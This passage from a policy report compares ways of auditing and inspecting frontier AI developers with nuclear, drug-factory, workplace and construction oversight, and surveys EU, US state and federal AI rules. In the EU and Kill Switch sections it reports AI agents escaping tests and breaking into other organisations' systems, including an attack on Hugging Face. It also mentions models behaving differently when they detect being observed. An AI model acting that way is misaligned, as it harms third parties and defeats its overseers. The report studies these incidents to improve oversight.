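Raji and colleagues also want auditors to answer precise questions, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. A company can fail that test, whereas the general question of whether the system is biased gives an auditor little to work with. Precise questions are harder to set for frontier AI, because few laws define a safe model or a safe training process. The board would have to write much of the standard itself, and it would need experts to do so.

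Brundage and colleagues also want accredited auditors and an oversight board, so the two proposals overlap a good deal. They differ most on who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues let the audited company pay for audits below AAL-3 and require someone else to pay from that level up, whereas Raji and colleagues treat independent selection or payment as a basic condition of a useful audit.

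Supervising auditors also has drawbacks. Making a company change auditors regularly brings in a new perspective but loses what the last auditor learned. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on rotation as mixed. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, so strict rules on rotation and conflicts of interest might leave none eligible. The state would still need skilled staff to spot a poor audit, although Stein and colleagues found that agencies that supervise auditors can rely more on generalists than agencies that do the technical work themselves.

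Some auditors want rules too. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assessments. She points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

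Schellman is already accredited, so such rules could give it an advantage over newer research groups. Desai's complaint about uneven rigour is still sound. But her rules are much milder than the academic proposal, because they would still let a developer choose and pay its own assessor.

### Trust but verify

California leaves much of the standard to the companies but gives officials the job of verifying their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then have the power to check the companies'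 claims about the risks and about how well the practices work.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure and incident reports are partly meant to give lawmakers better evidence for the next law. That makes sense when nobody is sure what a good standard would contain, but in the meantime officials are largely checking companies against promises the companies wrote.

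The verifying half is also weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive about SB 53, but they agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. (One contributor to their study has since joined Anthropic, and another the state's emergency services office.) Licensed auditors could fill some of this gap by checking the companies' disclosures on the state's behalf.

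### Where the three views disagree on the facts

Supporters of market-led auditing, public inspection and supervised auditing disagree partly about values, such as how much power the state should have over AI. But much of their disagreement is about four questions that evidence could help answer.

The case for public inspectors relies heavily on deterrence. Inspectors can prevent faults by making developers more careful, and a count of the faults they catch would miss that benefit. But the effect may not last. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. If AI developers behave the same way, occasional announced visits would achieve little.

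Supporters of market-led auditing expect reputation, along with some public rules, to keep auditors honest about the companies that pay them. Supporters of supervised auditing think the way auditors are chosen and paid has to change, and they can cite a randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them. If reputation were enough for AI auditors, a central fund would add bureaucracy for little gain.

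Brundage and colleagues expect developers to be more open with an assessor they trust than with an official who can punish them. Supporters of public inspection expect inspectors with legal powers to learn more than assessors who rely on a company's goodwill, especially when the company has something to hide. The ideal test would compare what the same developer showed a trusted assessor and a public inspector about the same system.

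Legal powers and independent payment don't give auditors or officials the technical skill to recognise a fault. Desai argues that researchers who test models and professionals who audit companies know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge every part of an AI system. Experts also disagree about what a competent check involves. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that having people read random samples doesn't help them anticipate new problems. A board that licensed auditors would have to take at least a provisional position on that dispute before it could define a competent audit.

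## What public inspectors can demand of AI developers and of other industries

How much inspectors can find depends partly on what the law lets them see. Officials can see a great deal at American nuclear plants and drug factories, though they inspect the two in very different ways. As of December 2026, governments' powers over AI developers were newer and mostly narrower.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

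The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two inspectors at each site with a working nuclear power plant. They have offices there and spend their days touring the plant, watching staff run and repair equipment, and reading logs. Specialists in subjects such as fire protection visit from regional offices. Inspectors can usually stay at one site for no more than seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

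The NRC's regulations, as they stood when President Trump ordered a rewrite in 2025, give these inspectors broad access. The plant's owner must give them free office space and let them move around as freely as a regular employee. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can read the plant's records and talk to workers in private, and the owner may not punish an employee for raising a safety concern.

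Resident inspectors can't normally shut down a reactor on their own authority, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a licence immediately, without going to court first. It can also fine an owner more than $300,000 a day for each violation. It publishes most inspection reports, leaving out sensitive security matters.

Nuclear plant owners and other licence holders fund almost all of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees. But an owner can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a critical report. So industry money doesn't have to compromise an inspector, as long as the company being inspected has no say in who does the work.

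Even this much access doesn't guarantee that inspectors find serious faults. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressurised water. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the site. An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. The main problem was a failure to recognise evidence of a fault, rather than a lack of legal access, and AI inspectors would probably struggle to recognise such evidence too.

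### Inspecting drug factories

The FDA inspects drug factories periodically instead of stationing people there. Its investigators can enter at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and a written notice. In a factory that makes prescription drugs, they can examine equipment, materials, processes and most records that bear on whether the drugs comply with the law. Congress excluded financial data, pricing and some research data from these inspections. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand records before a visit or instead of one. Investigators also question staff, but the inspection section of the statute doesn't explicitly let them compel answers.

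A factory that refuses an inspection breaks the law. Since 2012, it has also been illegal to sell drugs from a factory that delays, limits or refuses an inspection, because the law treats those drugs as adulterated. An AI developer, by contrast, can turn away a voluntary auditor and keep selling its model.

At the end of a visit, FDA investigators give the managers a written list of any problems they saw. The agency publishes its warning letters and a database of inspection outcomes. It usually needs a court order to close an American factory, but it can block imports and delay the approval of new drugs on its own. Taxes and industry fees help pay for the work.

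The FDA chooses which factories to inspect largely by risk, and years can pass between visits. The US Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2019 that the FDA almost always inspected domestic plants unannounced but could give foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, which may have let them fix problems before inspectors arrived. The FDA said in 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

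An inspector could find missing test records or poor security in a single visit to an AI developer. But a frontier developer may train and use several models between visits, so the inspector would have to rely on the company's records for most of that period. Stationing inspectors on site, as the US does at nuclear plants, would address this problem better but require many more staff.

### What inspection achieves

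The best evidence that inspection reduces harm comes from workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency chose at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

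Choosing workplaces at random matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected workplaces look worse than others. The study also took its injury counts from workers' compensation claims, not inspectors' reports, so inspectors couldn't improve the result by changing what they wrote down. The result is strong evidence that inspections with legal force can make people safer.

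The study is weaker evidence about how well inspectors detect faults, because the researchers measured injuries and not the share of faults that inspectors found. Some of the benefit may have come from managers who tidied up after a visit or took safety more seriously. The hazards were also familiar, such as machines without guards, and written rules already covered them. An inspector at a frontier AI developer would have far fewer settled rules to apply.

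More inspection of the same kind may also add little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants and inspected the others as usual. Inspectors cited plants in the first group for breaking pollution standards more than twice as often. But they did not find more plants there that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and they did not impose costly penalties more often. The extra visits only slightly improved compliance and did not significantly reduce average pollution.

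The main reason seems to be that the regulator already knew which plants were likely to have the biggest problems. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits went to plants regardless of its suspicions, so they mostly reached plants with smaller problems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and a regulator catches three of them in ten well-chosen visits. Ten more visits to plants picked at random would reach an average of 0.5 extreme polluters, including any the regulator had already caught. Doubling the number of visits in this way would therefore raise the number caught by at most 17% on average.

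Duflo and her colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on their assumptions about how the regulator and the plants behave. They also found that doubling the visits did not identify more of the worst offenders, and this result doesn't depend on the model.

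The California and Gujarat results are reasonably consistent. The California study mostly compared getting a random visit with not getting one, while the Gujarat experiment added random visits to a system that already targeted the worst plants. The Gujarat regulator also reserved serious penalties for extreme cases, so another visit posed little threat to most plants.

A regulator of frontier AI has only a few companies to watch, rather than hundreds of sites, but it would still have to decide which models, training runs and internal systems to examine within each company. A private auditor with close access could help by telling officials where to look, even when it can't prove a fault. Counting only the faults that auditors find and regulators miss would leave out this benefit, because officials would get the credit for the discovery.

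### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest AI powers now in force. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

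Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (a danger on a very large scale), it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that refuse access or give misleading answers can be fined.

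The three articles would let EU officials examine a dangerous model closely, but they do not mention a right to enter a developer's offices unannounced, interview staff in private or station an inspector on site. Officials would therefore find it harder to learn how the staff had handled the model.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered safety measures, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies replied.

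The EU hasn't yet created a general duty for AI developers to undergo a full third-party audit. Virkkunen called outside testing an obligation for the most capable models, but the Act's wording is looser. It requires developers to evaluate those models, and its preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The voluntary code of practice is firmer about using independent evaluators but allows exceptions.

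The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported in October that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

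Virkkunen said officials had to question the companies because, despite the incident reports they had filed, the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report can't reveal an incident that the company hasn't noticed, and further questions may not reveal it either, so someone would have to look at the logs.

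Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information, which means it had not yet used its powers to test or withdraw a model.

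It's also unclear how far the Act covers models that developers are still testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Many of the Act's duties also start only when a company makes a model available in the EU. On that reading, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months with few obligations to the AI Office.

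There is also a good argument that the rules cover internal deployment. Article 55 tells developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from *developing* a model, as well as selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources also suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to make about a company that already sells a powerful model in Europe, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, than about a developer that has released nothing there. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, EU officials' access is least certain for internal deployment.

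### American state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to tell the public and the state about their safety work but doesn't provide for inspections to check it. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

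SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials one source of information that the company doesn't control. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't require an independent audit or create a force of inspectors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of the same approach. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's financial regulator. The office could bring in specialist staff, but it too will depend mainly on developers' disclosures for routine evidence.

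Illinois goes further. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, how long companies keep the audit results, and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording, so it isn't a neutral judge of the law's merits. Huxiu notes that the law covers model development, but that its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. The annual audit is therefore one of the few ways an outsider might learn about risks inside the company before a release.

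California has also started to regulate the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together working groups to write standards for independent verifiers, the private organisations that check developers. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to buy an audit. In Virginia, a legislative commission is still studying how the state might license auditors.

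These state laws could work well together, with Illinois creating demand for audits and California deciding who is competent to do them. But a register can create false assurance if auditors can join it without showing much skill. The standards set under SB 813 will therefore matter more than the number of registered auditors. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, so weaknesses in California's approach could also spread.

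### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a much stronger system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bill would send licensed private verifiers into the biggest AI companies and have them report to the government.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had substantially followed its own safety framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, so companies would have less room to set themselves easy standards.

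The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough, including for models used only internally. It would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and would have to state any important limits on that access in its report. This is close to the access a nuclear inspector has, although the verifier would be a private organisation.

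The verifier would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report from the department. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce the verifier's findings. That would allow a back-check, an independent repeat of an auditor's measurement to see whether the auditor reported truthfully. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do the repeat, and a verifier has little reason to expose its own mistakes.

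The bill leaves other weaknesses too:

- The developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed organisations, so a lenient one might win more business.
- The standard is hard to apply. Safeguards would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both.
- Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes that they failed to prevent. The fear of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.
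- The text is unclear about how much officials would see of the annual audit. One clause gives them a redacted copy on request, while another tells developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Refusing a verifier access for a year could therefore cost up to $365 million. The richest developers could still afford that, and the power to suspend a model would probably worry them more.

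As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting, which could undercut the laws in Illinois and California. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, but by late November she had not published the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help her version, but President Trump could veto it.

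Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but as written it might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

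### Voluntary arrangements

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies for several of the same things but doesn't compel them to comply. Each signatory promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee responsibility for the results. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

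In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met some of these deadlines. Comparing the audits will be harder because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the Accord sets no common testing method.

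The Accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), suggests that such voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model caused harm, a claimant might argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. This would give developers a useful incentive to hire one, but it would work slowly and mostly after harm had occurred.

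In a June order, the federal government also asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month allows time for some tests, but by then it is too late for officials to observe the model's training. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration also kept its framework for frontier models private. Outsiders who can't read the criteria can't tell how much it means when a model satisfies them.

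Britain relies on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise but no power to compel developers to cooperate. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models that developers agree to share. Taxpayers fund it, but it depends on developers for continued access, and it can't block a release if it finds something dangerous.

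### How the powers compare

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, described earlier, is the voluntary audit in this table.

| Regime | Compulsion | Access | Continuity | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants (NRC) | Yes | Premises, records and staff | Daily presence | Most inspection reports | Daily fines; licence suspension |
| US drug factories (FDA) | Yes | Premises and most records on drug quality | Periodic visits, chosen by risk | Warning letters and inspection outcomes | Import bans; seizure, closure or prosecution through the courts |
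| EU AI Act | Yes | Documents, answers and models, including source code | When the Commission asks | No routine publication of replies | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of a model |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | Developer's reports | Regular summaries and incident reports | Safety framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Disclosure only | Developer's reports | Regular disclosures and incident reports | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
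| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, through a private auditor | Access for the auditor under rules in the law | Annual | Audit results, under rules in the law | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, through private verifiers | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension of a model |
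| White House Accord | No | Whatever the company and auditor agree | No fixed schedule for audits | No duty to publish | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Whatever the developer shares | Tests of selected models | Some results | None |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Close to an employee's, with exclusions | Embedded staff | METR's findings, subject to redaction | None |

On paper, METR's access to Anthropic is closer to a nuclear inspector's than the access AI laws now in force give officials. But no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement, and a developer with more to hide could decline to start one.

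A good private auditor could therefore add a lot today, partly because officials see so little. That advantage would shrink if the Commission began testing models itself or if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. The bill would entitle Commerce officials to a verifier's full report and the evidence behind it. If the department had people who knew what to look for, they could use that evidence to find faults the verifier had missed.

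## Whether weak inspection of contractors leads to poor work and concealment

Legal powers of inspection are worth having only if companies do worse work, or hide more of it, when nobody looks closely. Construction is a good place to test this, because builders routinely cover much of their work as they build.

### Work that later work hides

A concrete floor gets much of its strength from the steel bars inside it. Anyone can count the bars before the builder pours the concrete, but afterwards the client needs scanning equipment or has to cut into the floor. A contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves on materials, and is least likely to be caught saving on parts that nobody will look at later. Clients therefore often require the builder to stop and wait for an inspector before covering the work.

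Some invented numbers show why the timing of an inspection matters. Suppose that leaving out some of the steel saves a contractor $1,000. If an inspector notices before the concrete is poured, fixing it costs the contractor $3,000. If not, there is a 1% chance that the fault is discovered years later and costs the contractor $50,000, an expected loss of $500.

With a 50% chance of inspection before the pour, the expected loss is 0.5 × $3,000 + 0.5 × $500 = $1,750, so cheating doesn't pay. With a 10% chance, it is 0.1 × $3,000 + 0.9 × $500 = $750, and the contractor comes out $250 ahead. (This assumes that the inspector always spots the missing steel.)

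Most bad work probably isn't this calculated. Workers in a hurry forget things, and the same inspection catches their mistakes. So weak inspection can remove a deterrent and also leave honest errors in place.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villagers learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials who had stolen money risked disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

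Most of the roads had a base of sand, a layer of large rocks and a covering of gravel. After the villages finished building, Olken's engineers dug ten holes at random in each road and measured the layers. His team also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Nobody told the villagers about this survey until the engineers arrived. Some sand and gravel always gets lost during construction, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

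In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data reduces it to 4.8 points. The evidence is clearer when culverts, retaining walls and similar works are counted along with the roads.

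Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Villages reported the price of rock and sand accurately but claimed to have used more than the engineers found in the road. A visitor can check a price by asking another supplier, but measuring the depth of a buried layer is much harder. Some villages had put asphalt over their roads and refused to let the engineers break it, so Olken had to leave those roads out.

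The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages that only expected a visit afterwards, and the engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Counting the faults that auditors caught would therefore have left out most of the benefit. This supports the claim that inspectors make people more careful, at least when the inspection is certain and the results are public.

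The audits also had limits. Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when officials knew for certain that auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily spending ledger properly and 17% lacked enough receipts, which may be suspicious but doesn't prove theft.

The auditors' scores for paperwork predicted how much money was missing, but their scores for the road's physical quality did not, perhaps because a road can look fine from above even when there is too little rock underneath.

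Officials may also have switched to kinds of misconduct that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the person in charge of a project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages. Overall, 30% of households had such work. Olken thinks hiring relatives was probably a substitute for stealing, but he can't rule out that officials hired them because they trusted them to work hard.

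He also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Workers had a personal reason to object to stolen wages, while the whole village shared the loss from a thin layer of rock.

The comparison with contractors is imperfect because elected village teams built these roads themselves. But the teams had a similar opportunity, since they controlled the money and covered up the evidence as they worked.

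### Audit risk in Brazil

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) tested the effect of a smaller increase in the chance of an audit. In May 2009, Brazil's federal audit agency drew 120 municipalities in a public lottery and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. That gave each municipality a 25% chance, compared with about 5% a year in the rest of the country.

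The agency then audited 30 municipalities from each group. In the ordinary group, about 32% of purchases showed evidence of corruption, such as a fake tender or a contract steered to a favoured firm. The higher risk of an audit reduced this by about 15 percentage points. It also reduced the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases by about 10 points, from about 18%. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could limit who could bid. Open auctions already had less corruption, and the higher audit risk reduced it little further.

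The same threat had no detectable effect on public health services, though the estimates are imprecise and a moderate improvement is possible. These services were often poor. About half of households said community health workers visited less than once a month, although the rules required monthly visits. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that officials responded where auditors could prove wrongdoing and the penalties were serious. Officials have to document every step of a purchase, and fraud can mean prison. A health worker can deny a patient's claim that the clinic was closed, and the worst likely penalty is losing their job.

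Unlike Olken's study, the Brazilian study measures corruption by what the auditors found, so some officials in the high-risk group may have hidden their corruption better instead of reducing it. Litschig and Zamboni acknowledge this, but reply that hiding corruption takes effort and that the improvement also appears in violations that are hard to hide, such as using a type of tender that is illegal for a purchase of that size. Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it.

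### When oversight slows the work

American evidence, by contrast, seems to show that closer supervision can make contractors' work slower and more expensive. Calvo, Cui and Serpa (2019), in *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, studied 262,857 projects for 71 federal agencies. Officials actively supervised contractors on projects with budgets above a cutoff and waived most checks below it. The cutoff was $150,000, according to Haynes, in *Optimizing Oversight for Improved Project Delivery*. Projects just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar in other ways, so comparing them gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of supervision. Supervision increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%.

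Supervision did the most harm when the contractor was new to government work, the work was labour-intensive, or the contract paid a fixed fee with performance bonuses. It did little harm, and sometimes helped, when the contractor was experienced or the government paid for time and materials. Serpa told Haynes that paperwork may slow people down, but called this "purely conjecture".

*Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) helps explain the result. It examines the US government's decision in October 2010 to exempt more of its service contracts from official checks. Exempt contracts did 7.2% better on time and 5.3% better on cost, which agrees with the finding that official checks get in the way. But there was no significant effect among government offices with a good record of managing contracts, so the harm seems to have come mainly from less competent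 offices that imposed too much red tape.

Another study of American federal contracts supports this explanation. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, found that more competent offices had fewer delays, smaller overruns and fewer renegotiated contracts. Official monitoring also does not always slow projects down. Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021) studied a law under which an Italian regional government monitored important public works run by local authorities, and found that the monitoring sped up the projects.

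Giuffrida and Rovigatti also found a type of private oversight that worked. Builders on larger federal construction projects must buy a performance bond, which makes an insurer pay if the builder fails to finish the job. Removing this requirement worsened performance by 9% on time and 4.2% on cost. The insurer has its own money at stake, so it investigates builders first and charges risky ones more, which makes them less likely to win the contract. This finding is more encouraging for private oversight in general than for auditing, because the bonds helped mainly by keeping weak firms out, and an auditor usually loses no money if a company it approved later fails.

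### What reconciles the results

The most important difference between these studies is that Olken measured the materials in the road, while the American studies measured time and cost. A contractor that leaves out half the steel may finish early and under budget. If an inspector makes it put the steel back, the delay counts against oversight in the American figures, even though the building is safer. The American studies therefore can't show whether supervision improved the quality of the work.

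Calvo and colleagues found that oversight was especially disruptive in fixed-fee contracts with performance bonuses. But a fixed fee also gives a contractor the strongest reason to save on materials. The extra delay may have been pure waste, or some of it may have been the time needed to do the work properly.

The type of check matters too. In Indonesia, auditors inspected the construction and the accounts, and read out the results in front of people who knew the officials. Much American supervision consisted of forms, cost certificates and approvals, and requiring more of these may only produce more paperwork. An audit that checks physical work or original records, and leads to consequences, is more likely to change how people behave.

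Inspection probably reduces poor work when people know it is coming, the inspector can prove a fault, and someone faces consequences for it. It also takes time, and incompetent inspectors can waste a lot of it. This is a reason to be wary of judging AI auditors by how little they delay a model's release.

### The missing bolts on a Boeing 737

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Four bolts are supposed to stop it from sliding out of place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which published its final report in 2025, found that all four were missing when the plane left the factory.

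Spirit AeroSystems, a Boeing supplier, built the plane's body in Kansas and sent it to Boeing's factory near Seattle with five faulty rivets beside the plug. In September 2023 workers opened the plug so that Spirit's staff there could replace the rivets. Someone then closed it without putting the bolts back. Workers fitted insulation and cabin panels over it, and Boeing delivered the plane at the end of October.

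Boeing required workers to create a record when they removed an installed part. It had no such record for the door plug, so nothing prompted a quality inspector to check that the bolts were back. Some of the best evidence that bolts were missing was a photograph that Boeing staff had sent each other while discussing the cabin fittings. It showed the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible positions.

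The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, leaves most routine inspection to the manufacturer. The FAA approves the manufacturer's quality system and audits how well that system works, and the manufacturer is responsible for checking its suppliers. The FAA also lets approved Boeing employees do some certification work on its behalf.

After two fatal crashes of earlier 737 MAX planes, the FAA took back one of those jobs in 2019, when it decided that its own staff would issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. This didn't help with the door plug, because by the time of the final checks the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing.

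The safety board put most of the blame on Boeing for failing to give factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow the rules on removed parts. It also criticised the FAA, whose surveillance and audit planning had not made Boeing fix the underlying cause of its repeated trouble with those rules.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view of the FAA in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). The FAA did not use data to decide what to audit, and it did not design its audits to assess a whole factory. It also did not adequately ensure that Boeing and its suppliers could make parts that matched the approved design.

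The case is good evidence that a serious fault can survive several layers of checking once someone has covered it. It is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment. Leaving out a record hides a fault just as well as destroying one, but the safety board blamed the failure on poor training and supervision, not a plot to deceive inspectors. We also can't tell from one accident how much bad work stricter inspection would have prevented.

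### Why recorded faults mislead

Weak inspectors find fewer of the faults that exist, so counting the faults in inspectors' reports can make weak inspection seem to lead to better work even when it leads to worse.

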